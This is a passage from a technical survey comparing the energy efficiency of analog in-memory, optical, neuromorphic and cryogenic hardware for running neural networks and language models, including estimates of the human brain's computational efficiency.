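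In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) considers it difficult to get more than about 10 bits of precision from any analog computer. That would rule out most scientific computing, but neural networks can run with 8 bits or fewer.

### Multiplying inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing stores the weights in a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small memory device at every crossing. Each device has an adjustable conductance G, which says how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the device where row i meets column j passes a current of Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ. By Kirchhoff's current law, all the currents entering a vertical wire add up, so the wire delivers

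Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ

which is one element of the matrix-vector product. The weights never leave the memory. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight at least two devices and subtract one current from the other.

The devices are much less exact than digital memory. IBM's chips use phase-change memory, a material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass. Heating pulses set the mixture. Afterwards the glassy part slowly relaxes, and the conductance drifts down as

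G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

With a typical exponent ν of 0.05, a device conducts 42% as well after a year as it did after one second. If every device drifted alike, the chip could compensate by scaling up its outputs. But if one device has an exponent of 0.04 and another 0.06, two weights that started equal differ by a factor of 1.4 after a year. Resistive memory stores a weight in a thin conducting filament, whose conductance jumps randomly when single atoms move. Both kinds of device also miss their target conductance slightly every time the chip programs them.

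The wires limit the size of a crossbar. A column wire that crosses N devices has a resistance proportional to N and carries a current proportional to N, so it dissipates power proportional to N³. With N such wires, the loss grows as N⁴, while the useful work grows only as N². Voltage also drops along the wire, so distant devices receive less than they should. Wright and colleagues expect wire losses to dominate in very large crossbars. They put the largest programmable arrays at about a million weights, and the largest chips, which combine many arrays, at fewer than 100 million. The main difficulty for crossbars is that enlarging the array reduces the conversion energy per operation but increases the wire losses.

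*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes IBM's best-documented chip, which has 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that the chip performs 63.1 trillion operations per second and 9.76 trillion per joule, and that it captioned photographs well. At that efficiency, a multiplication and an addition together use 0.2 picojoules, about two-thirds of the A100's figure and four times the conversion energy in the table for N = 256.

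*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a second IBM chip, which reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule. In its largest test, a speech recognition network with 45 million weights ran on 140 million devices across five chips and was nearly as accurate as ordinary software. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, a resistive-memory chip that recognized 84.7% of spoken commands in a standard test and was about twice as energy-efficient as earlier chips of its kind.

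These results are respectable for chips made on old processes, but they are not a breakthrough in efficiency. Nvidia's 5 nm digital test chip, described earlier, reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 4 bits. The gap in capacity is even larger. The 64-core chip holds 4.2 million weights, so a language model with 70 billion weights would need about 17,000 such chips.

### Language models on noisy hardware

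Text generation is hard on analog hardware because an autoregressive model feeds each token it produces back into its input, so one wrong token affects everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds. In simulations, and in tests that ran partly on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights. The advantage seems to come from committing to each token later, when more of the surrounding text is settled. Controlled tests ruled out the more obvious explanation, that noise averages out over the rounds.

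Training can also make a model more tolerant of analog errors. *Analog Foundation Models* (NeurIPS 2025) adapted two small language models to analog noise and coarse converters. The adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. But retraining a whole model takes a lot of computation. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) leaves the original weights fixed on the arrays and trains a small set of extra weights to compensate for errors. The method also reshapes the inputs to reduce noise, which improved results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

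The key-value cache is a separate problem, because it changes with every token and analog memory is slow to write and wears out. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) proposes keeping the cache in noisy analog storage, except for the entries of 128 important tokens out of a working set of 2,560. Its simulated noise is based on measurements of hundreds of chips. All this work suggests that analog accuracy is a manageable problem for small models. It is much weaker evidence about energy use, or about models with hundreds of billions of weights.

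### Multiplying with light

Optical computers use the same idea with different physics. Light helps because it can carry a much wider range of frequencies than a wire, millions of beams can work side by side and even cross, and it loses very little energy as it travels. The advantage does not come from light's speed, because according to McMahon, signals in a silicon waveguide travel only about twice as fast as those in a chip's wires.

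One design is a mesh of interferometers on a chip. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves by each of the two exits, which serves as an adjustable weight. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can mix N beams in any way that conserves energy, and two meshes with a column of attenuators between them can represent any N × N matrix. For N = 128, the two meshes need about 16,000 interferometers.

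Free-space designs send light through air and lenses. Each input sets the brightness of one light source, and a lens spreads its light over a row of pixels in a screen called a spatial light modulator. Each pixel multiplies the input by an adjustable weight by letting through that fraction of the light. Another lens gathers the light from each column onto a detector, which adds it up. McMahon's group has done about 500,000 multiplications in a single pass this way, though slow inputs and outputs left the machine many orders of magnitude behind a digital chip.

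The light energy needed per multiplication falls as vectors get longer. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages n is typically off by about √n. An accuracy of one part in 256 therefore takes about 65,000 photons, however many products the detector adds up. If it adds up ten thousand, each multiplication needs only about 6.5 photons. At a wavelength common in telecommunications, all 65,000 photons carry about 0.008 picojoules, less than a thousandth of the 12 picojoules needed for conversion.

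Anderson and colleagues tested whether language models can use this effect. Their free-space prototype was too small and slow to run a whole model, so they ran samples of a small model's arithmetic on it and built the measured errors into a simulation. The simulated models, with 12 layers, predicted text almost as well as digital ones unless the noise was very high. As the models got wider, the light needed per multiplication fell nearly in proportion. The researchers extrapolated to an energy advantage over the A100 of 140-fold for a model with 530 billion weights, and about 8,500-fold for a hypothetical one with 4 quadrillion.

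Those estimates assume a machine, not yet built, that multiplies a vector by a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. McMahon names the same matrix size, at one product per nanosecond, as the most promising near-term target. He expects optical machines to need vectors of more than about 10,000 numbers before they overtake digital chips. He thinks they will probably outperform digital chips first on tasks where the input is already light, such as processing the view in front of a camera, because that input needs no conversion.

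### The 2025 prototypes

*Nature* published papers on three optical computers in 2025. The American company Lightmatter built the one closest to a general AI accelerator. It has four optical cores of 128 by 128 weights and ran the image network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for a competitor, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that Lightmatter's computer kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on a standard image test without retraining.

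Lightmatter gets this accuracy by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplifying the analog result before conversion. An exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers has 23 bits, far more than the converter can capture. Amplifying the signal eightfold recovers three of the lowest bits, but any result above an eighth of the full range then overloads the converter. Accuracy still improves overall because most results are below that limit.

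Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the company's optical processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.82 trillion operations per joule, compared with roughly 2.5 trillion for Nvidia's B200 at 16 bits. The package contains a million optical components and 50 billion transistors, so most of the machine is electronic. Some of the electronics keep every optical component stable as the temperature changes.

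The second prototype, PACE, from Lightelligence, aims for low delay instead. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, report 3 nanoseconds per cycle for a 64-by-64 matrix of weights. Liu and colleagues put its average precision at 7.61 bits, but its inputs are single bits, light or dark. PACE solves Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices, by repeating the matrix multiplication until the answer settles. Liu and colleagues say it does this about 100 times faster than GPUs. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it is 500 times faster and takes 5 nanoseconds per problem. A solution takes many 3-nanosecond cycles, so the 5-nanosecond figure is probably for a single step.

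Both machines use light to carry the inputs and electronics to add up the products, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. McMahon warns that this makes it hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from optics and how much from analog addition, which a crossbar can also do.

In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues describe a Microsoft machine that avoids most conversions between analog and digital signals. It feeds its output back to its input through analog circuits about every 20 nanoseconds, and converts the result only once the values stop changing. This suits equilibrium models, a less common kind of neural network whose answer is such a stable state. The loop also corrects some of its own noise, because each pass pulls the values back toward the answer.

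The prototype has 16 light sources and 16 detectors, which give it 256 weights of 9 bits each. It can handle 4,096 weights by running 16 small models in turn. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched a digital simulation's for 99.8% of the images. But a digital layer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16, and that layer alone has 12,544 weights. Kalinin and colleagues project that a version with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the prototype holds at once, would perform 500 trillion operations per joule.

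### Size, nonlinearity and loading

Optical components cannot shrink much below the wavelength of light. McMahon gives a density of up to a million components per square centimeter on a flat chip, compared with about 10 billion transistors. Products are far less dense. Each of Lightmatter's cores covers 349 square millimeters and holds about 4,700 weights per square centimeter. At that density, the 100 million weights of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix would cover 2.1 square meters. Free-space machines can use the third dimension, but a modulator with 10 million pixels holds only 10 million weights, so the 530-billion-weight model would need 53,000 modulators.

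A second obstacle is that light beams pass through one another without effect. That is useful for wiring, but a neural network needs a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting every negative number to zero. Most machines convert the signal to electronics for this step, which adds overhead at every layer. *Nonlinear optoelectronic engine drives monolithic integrated photonic computing* (Zhu and Zhu, 2025) describes a compact alternative, in which a detector turns the light into a current that directly controls a ring-shaped modulator on a second beam. Brightness also cannot go below zero, so the prototype used by Anderson and colleagues must split each product into four to handle negative numbers.

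Loading weights may be the most serious obstacle for large models. A 128-by-128 core has 16,384 weights to load, but only 256 inputs and outputs in total to convert for each vector it multiplies. If loading a number takes about as much energy as converting one, the core has to use the same weights for 64 vectors before the loading energy per vector falls to that of the conversions. Training and processing long prompts reuse weights that much, but generating text for a single user does not, so an optical core that is smaller than its model runs into the same memory wall as a GPU.

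### A trillion weights in glass

Wright and colleagues propose physical foundation models, in which a network's weights would be fixed in a material during manufacture and so never need loading. The material would carry out the whole network's computation. Their main example is a long glass rod, in which variations about the size of a wavelength bend the light and act as weights. The light pulses are intense enough that the glass responds nonlinearly, and this response replaces the steps between layers.

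| Weights | Size of the glass | Energy per pass | Energy per pass on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.0001 J | 1 J |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 0.001 J | 1,000 J |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 0.01 J | 1,000,000 J |

The advantage grows with size because the model needs only as many inputs as the cube root of its number of weights, and the same number of outputs. The smallest rod has 10,000 of each. Wright and colleagues allow 100 picojoules per input or output, about 2 microjoules in total, so most of the 100 microjoules goes into making the pulse strong enough.

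They call these physics calculations, not engineering designs, and warn that their estimates for the surrounding electronics may be off by more than a factor of ten. The comparison with GPUs also favors the glass, since a GPU can run any model. A digital chip with hardwired weights would be a fairer comparison. Llama 3 70B represents each token by 8,192 numbers, so one pass with an input of 10,000 numbers has room for little more than one token, and a chatbot would still need to store the rest of the conversation elsewhere.

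Designing the rod could be harder than making it. Engineers would have to train the network by simulating light moving through a trillion variations in glass, which takes far more computation than simulating a matrix product, and the finished rod would never match the simulation exactly. Small digital networks before and after the glass could correct some of the mismatch. If every copy came out differently, each would need its own correction. Wright and colleagues also considered electronic versions but left them out of their estimates, partly because the crossbar results depended heavily on assumptions about wire losses.

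### From one operation to a whole system

Efficiency figures for these machines cover very different amounts of hardware. The table converts each figure to trillions of operations per joule, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. *LightIN* describes a small interferometer mesh with 6.22 bits of precision.

| Machine | Weights held at once | Precision | Evidence | Trillion operations per joule |
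|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightIN | 16 | 6 bits | Reported for the chip | 1.1 |
| Lightmatter | 65,536 | 16 bits, shared scale | Measured, including lasers | 0.82 |
| IBM, 64 cores | 4.2 million | 8 bits | Measured, chip only | 9.8 |
| Recent GPUs (Kalinin and colleagues) | Billions | 8 bits | Rated, whole device | 4.5 |
| Microsoft, scaled up | 100 million | 8 bits | Projected | 500 |
| Anderson and colleagues, 100-fold advantage | Billions | 5 to 8 bits | Simulated | 670 |

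Every figure above 10 is a projection or a simulation. Anderson and colleagues' 0.3 picojoules for the A100 implies 6.7 trillion operations per joule. That is more than Kalinin and colleagues give for newer GPUs, so the Anderson comparison is not biased against digital hardware. But GPUs will improve before any of these machines reaches full size, and Anderson and colleagues expect digital chips to gain about tenfold every seven years.

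A perfect analog core would also leave the energy used to read key-value caches unchanged. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving 180 users, each token took about 0.06 joules, and the weights made up only 70 of the 191 GB read at each step. A machine that kept every weight in place and did all the arithmetic with no energy would still use about 0.027 joules per token to read the users' caches, so it would cut the total only 2.3-fold. With a single user and a short context, it would save about 99% of the energy. Analog hardware is therefore more attractive for phones and robots than for busy data centers, provided that the model fits.

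Few of these machines have become products. Lightelligence released PACE in 2021 and followed it in March 2025 with a card that fits ordinary servers, according to its *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026). Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* lists a 128 by 128 matrix and 8-bit outputs for the new card. The company claims shorter delays than GPUs on certain algorithms, a narrower claim than better efficiency on AI in general. Lightmatter presents its processor as research for the future and says the company is now "fully committed" to connecting chips with light. Microsoft's computer remains a laboratory prototype.

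## Does the brain show that far more efficient hardware is possible?

The human brain is an existing computer that stores memory where it computes and works partly with analog signals. It runs on about 20 watts, less than 3% of the power of the 700-watt AI die in the earlier examples. Whether it is more efficient than the die depends on how much computation it does, which nobody can measure directly.

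### How the brain spends its energy

A neuron pumps ions across its membrane to maintain a voltage of 60 to 70 millivolts. Signals from other neurons arrive at junctions called synapses and push this voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down its output fiber, the axon, to thousands of other synapses. The pumps then use energy to move the ions back.

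*Synapses* describes an early energy budget for the rat cortex, which estimated that 47% of the energy went to spikes, 34% to the currents they cause in receiving neurons, 13% to maintaining the resting voltage, and 6% to recycling chemical signals and moving calcium. Researchers later reduced the share for spikes because that estimate was based on squid giant axons, which waste more energy than mammalian axons. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a spike lets in only 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum.

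Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or 1 watt. A neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes per second, but real neurons fire at fewer than 10, where they transmit the most information per unit of energy.

### How much computation would match the brain?

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. More efficient software might need fewer.

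Carlsmith's main method is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds one number to the neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike for complications raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), adds that this range also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires.

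Many older estimates used firing rates of 10 to 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers lower rates, partly because a 2003 study calculated that an average of 1.8 per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain uses. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 per second, so the rate remains uncertain.

| Method | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count signals at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Nobody knows how much biological detail matters |
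| Scale up from edge and motion detection in the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ | The retina does much more than this |
| Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | The networks may do far more arithmetic than necessary |
| Compare communication capacity with that of computers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ | Brains may balance communication and arithmetic differently |
| Divide 20 watts by Landauer's limit | Below 7 × 10²¹ | Gives only an upper bound, and assumes every FLOP erases a bit |

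Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He gave the most weight to the first method, where he found the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones. For example, noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that a computer need not model each one.

### The brain against an accelerator

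If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, its efficiency is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits and 5 × 10¹² at 8 bits, which Carlsmith guesses is enough precision for a synapse.

| Computation needed to match the brain | Brain's efficiency (FLOP/J) | Compared with a B200 at 16 bits | Compared with a B200 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.2× | 0.1× |
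| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹² | 2× | 1× |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 20× | 10× |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 200× | 100× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000× | 1,000× |

By the central estimate, the brain is 10 to 20 times more efficient than the accelerator, but the range runs from the accelerator being more efficient to the brain being a thousand times more efficient. These figures assume the accelerator runs at peak performance, so the brain's advantage is larger on workloads that leave the arithmetic circuits idle.

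The brain's lead in memory is clearer. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 TB, at about 4.7 bits each. Holding that much data would take about 300 to 3,000 accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, which would together draw 0.3 to 3 megawatts.

### Energy per word

People and language models both produce words, so we can compare the energy each uses per word. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute, which gives 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp then calculates the same figure for 12 language models from published measurements on Nvidia GPUs, counting two tokens per word. The models used significantly less energy per word than the brain.

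This result depends on what counts as part of the task. The table compares a person with the earlier 70-billion-weight model, run with short contexts, under several rules for what to count. It assumes that the model's chip draws 1,000 watts.

| What is counted | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person, whole body (100 watts) | 30 |
| Person, whole brain | 6 |
| Person, only the extra energy of focused thought | 0.3 |
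| Model, one user | 18 |
| Model, 180 users at once | 0.27 |

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain's energy use because a person cannot switch off the parts not needed for talking. This is reasonable when comparing a worker with a machine, but less so when comparing two kinds of hardware. The model is clearly more efficient only when it serves many users at once, as the paper stresses, whereas a brain handles one conversation and needs no batching. Words also differ in value, and a reasoning model may write many hidden tokens for each word the user sees.

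The comparison also leaves out the energy used for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. At 100 watts for the whole body, that is about 8 × 10¹⁰ joules. If the model then writes a trillion words, training adds 0.08 joules per word. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 40 years spreads the same energy over about 230 million words, or roughly 340 joules per word.

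The brain can be more efficient per operation and still use more energy per word because it does more computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a spoken word takes. The 70-billion-weight model does about 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for two tokens, about a thousandth as much. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and running the body, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much computation language itself requires.

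### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

The brain might still be a poor guide to what is possible if physics allows much better machines. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its kind and size.

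Cannell considers conventional computers, which turn all of each signal's energy into heat. He divides a wire into pieces about a nanometer long and assumes that each piece uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolts, the energy of a reasonably reliable bit, whenever a bit passes. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, close to the figure for real on-chip wires, and 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring. He then treats each signal at a synapse as an analog multiplication. 8-bit precision requires about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain, whose actual power Cannell puts at 10 watts, would then use only 5 to 50 times the minimum.

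Cannell also explains the brain's slowness as a way to save energy. A machine with the brain's design needs about 10 watts at 1 kHz but would need 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz. Running slowly lets a machine use a very large memory all at once without drawing too much power.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that physics does not require most of this energy. A computer can in principle recover a signal's energy, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, and a multiplier does not have to be analog. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and accepted that he should have said so more consistently.

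The argument about wires fails even for conventional computers. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest for technical criticisms of Cannell's claims. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance fully determine its electrical behavior. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so the wire does not copy the bit from one nanometer-sized piece to the next.

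Another entry gave a coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-meter cable that receives 1 watt of signal at 5 GHz loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 gigabits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is far too thick for a chip, but an on-chip wire could also beat the supposed limit by running at 0.05 volts, where it would use about 0.5 femtojoules per millimeter, although today's transistors need a larger voltage swing. The contest's organizer, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more skeptical of it.

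Biological systems can be inefficient too. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Some biological systems use chemical gradients with billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second gives 5 million to 500 million kT per signal.

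The brain may be nearly as efficient as its parts allow. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be close to their physical limit in size. That limit would constrain brains but not chips, which aren't made of neurons.

Standard physics thus shows that Cannell is wrong about wires. His estimates may be less wrong about how closely a practical irreversible machine could approach the true limits, which is an engineering question. The disagreement over 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is mainly about algorithms, because it depends on which details of the brain's activity matter to its performance, and energy limits don't determine that.

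### When do spikes save energy?

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's methods in silicon. In a simple spiking network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total V. At every time step the total decays slightly and the weights of any inputs that have just spiked are added:

V ← λV + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

Here λ is slightly less than 1, wᵢ is the weight of input i, and sᵢ is 1 if that input spiked and 0 otherwise. When V passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Updating V requires no multiplication by the inputs, and an event-driven chip does no work for inputs that don't spike.

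As *Neuromorphic engineering* explains, the chips also keep weights in memory beside the neurons that use them, to avoid costly reads from off-chip memory.

Spikes save energy only if they are rare. If the network needs T time steps to produce an answer and each neuron spikes in a fraction r of them, each weight is read and added r × T times. An ordinary network reads each weight once, multiplies once and adds once. In the earlier 45 nm figures, reading an 8-bit weight from on-chip SRAM takes at least 1.25 picojoules, multiplying takes 0.2, and adding takes about 0.03. A spike therefore takes 1.28 picojoules per synapse and the ordinary operation takes 1.48, so the spiking network uses less energy only if r × T is below 1.16.

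With ten time steps, neurons would have to spike in fewer than 12% of them. If half the ordinary network's inputs are zero and its chip skips them, the threshold falls to about 6%. If the ordinary chip instead reads each weight once for a batch of 32 inputs, it falls to about 2%. Sharing weight reads across inputs is harder on spiking chips because different inputs make different neurons fire.

Spikes are much better suited to sensors whose input changes little. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes Speck, a chip that combines a sensor with a spiking processor. Speck uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks.

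### TrueNorth, Hala Point, SpiNNaker2 and NorthPole

IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and used 63 milliwatts to detect objects in video at 30 frames per second. IBM reported that the chip used 176,000 times less energy per event than an ordinary processor simulating the same spiking network. That comparison favors TrueNorth, because nobody would choose to simulate spikes to detect objects on an ordinary processor. IBM also reported 46 billion synaptic operations per joule, which is about a hundredth of the B200's 8-bit efficiency, though TrueNorth used a much older manufacturing process.

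Intel's Loihi 2 chip has programmable neurons and can send spikes of different sizes. Hala Point, a 2024 system at Sandia National Laboratories, contains 1,152 of these chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, three times the B200's figure. But Intel tested it on a network with only about a tenth of its connections left after pruning and about a tenth of its neurons active at a time. If Intel's figure includes the skipped operations, the machine performed only roughly 1% of the operations counted, and it would lose nearly all of its advantage on a dense network.

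SpiNNaker2, developed at the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, combines 152 small processor cores with circuits for ordinary neural network arithmetic, so it can run both kinds of network. In 2023, researchers used it to run a small event-driven language model that matched an older type of network called an LSTM. They reported that it used less energy than conventional hardware when handling one request at a time.

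IBM abandoned spikes in its next chip, NorthPole, but kept memory next to the arithmetic circuits. The 2023 chip does dense arithmetic at 2 to 8 bits and has 224 MB of on-chip memory. On the image-recognition network ResNet-50, IBM reported that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12 nm process. This suggests that much of the benefit of brain-inspired hardware comes from short data paths, which don't require spikes. However, storing the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on-chip would take at least 157 NorthPole chips, even at 4 bits per weight.

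### Language models on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-weight language model for this chip. Most of the weights are −1, 0 or 1, so the model replaces matrix multiplication with additions. Its neurons pass 16-bit values instead of simple spikes. It replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, so its energy use per token does not rise with context length.

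The table compares it with models of similar size, using one request at a time. The ranges cover sequences of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Generation (tokens/s) | Generation (millijoules per token) | Prefill (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Same type of model, Nvidia H100 | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 | 0.9–6.1 |
| Llama-style model, Nvidia Jetson | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 6.8–11.7 |

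Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson, a small GPU module for devices outside data centers, and used roughly half the energy. The H100 used far more energy to generate text, but only a quarter of Loihi 2's energy to process long prompts, where it could handle many tokens together.

The baselines make Loihi 2 look better than it should. At 16 bits, the model occupies 0.74 GB, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second. The H100 was measured at only 13 tokens per second, 0.3% of that limit, so software overhead probably accounts for nearly all of the delay. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. The model in its original form also averaged only 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a 500-million-weight Qwen model, though the Qwen model had better training.

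*Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites an energy saving of up to tenfold over small GPUs for a similar model running on several Loihi 2 chips. Abreu and colleagues' results show a saving of at most threefold for text generation. Batching saves far more energy than either. Loihi 2 uses 0.4 joules per token, about three times the 0.13 joules that the illustrative 1,000-watt accelerator uses when it serves 180 users at once, even though the accelerator's model has 190 times as many weights.

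### Why neuromorphic chips remain a niche

Capacity is one obstacle. Hala Point can hold up to 128 billion synapses, so a 70-billion-weight model would fill more than half of its 1,152 chips, while one accelerator with 192 GB of memory can hold the same model. Neuromorphic designs usually rely on SRAM, which has nearly stopped shrinking.

Software is another obstacle. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level programs for the neurons, replace operations that Loihi 2 could not perform directly, and add special neurons to sum the values in a layer. Developers can run new models on GPUs with far less work. Olin-Ammentorp adds that the standard training method happened to suit parallel hardware that already existed, which helped both become dominant together.

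Olin-Ammentorp, who works in the field, also argues that it has often pursued the wrong goal. Large chipmakers already work hard to reduce the energy that multiplication uses, and on current trends a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within about a decade. Olin-Ammentorp instead recommends dense, cheap memory combined with computing circuits, hardware that learns while in use, and sensors that avoid converting analog signals to digital ones. These would help most in robots and other devices that have to respond at once rather than wait for a batch of requests.

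## Would superconducting or quantum computers help AI?

Nearly all the hardware described so far runs at or above room temperature. In the cold, transistors leak less, wires conduct better and thermal noise is weaker. But cooling takes energy. Moving heat Q from a chip at temperature T to surroundings at 300 K takes work of at least

W = Q × (300 − T)/T

This is 2.9 watts per watt of heat at 77 K and 74 at 4 K, and real refrigerators need several times more.

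### Ordinary chips at 77 K

Liquid nitrogen can cool a chip to about 77 K. The minimum gate voltage needed to change a transistor's current tenfold is proportional to temperature, so it falls from 60 millivolts at room temperature to about 15. Leakage almost disappears, and designers can lower the supply voltage. Thick copper wires conduct about eight times better than at room temperature, but thin wires improve less because electrons still collide with their surfaces.

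An ordinary chip cannot get most of the benefit of cooling, because its threshold voltage rises as it cools. *Optimized Cryo-CMOS Technology* (He, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 28 nm process with the doping adjusted to bring the threshold below 0.2 volts. The paper reports that, at 77 K, a ring of inverters ran 20% faster and a computing circuit used 37% less power.

Refrigeration uses more power than that saving. *SupeRBNN* (2023) gives the power needed for cooling at 77 K as 9.65 times the chip's own. A 700-watt chip that needed 37% less power at that temperature would draw about 4,700 watts including refrigeration. *Generic Cryo-CMOS Device Modeling and EDACompatible Platform for Reliable Cryogenic IC Design* (2022) cites a saving of 80% for redesigned SRAM. If that figure excludes cooling, total power use would still roughly double.

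To break even, the chip's power has to fall by 91%, which would mean lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to about 0.21. Lowering it to 0.18 volts, in full proportion to temperature, would cut total power by only 30%. Even that saving is unlikely, because random variation between transistors does not shrink in proportion to temperature. In the earlier example, the most extreme of ten billion transistors was about 165 millivolts from the average.

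### Josephson junctions

Some metals lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2025) puts that temperature at about 9 K for niobium and above 13 K for the niobium titanium nitride used at imec. Circuits made from either material usually run at about 4 K.

Their switch is the Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors separated by a barrier a few nanometers thick or less. Electrons in a superconductor travel in pairs, and the pairs can tunnel through the barrier without any voltage, up to a critical current of about 100 microamperes. Above that current, a brief voltage pulse appears. Its height multiplied by its duration always comes to one flux quantum:

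Φ₀ = h/2e ≈ 2 millivolts × 1 picosecond

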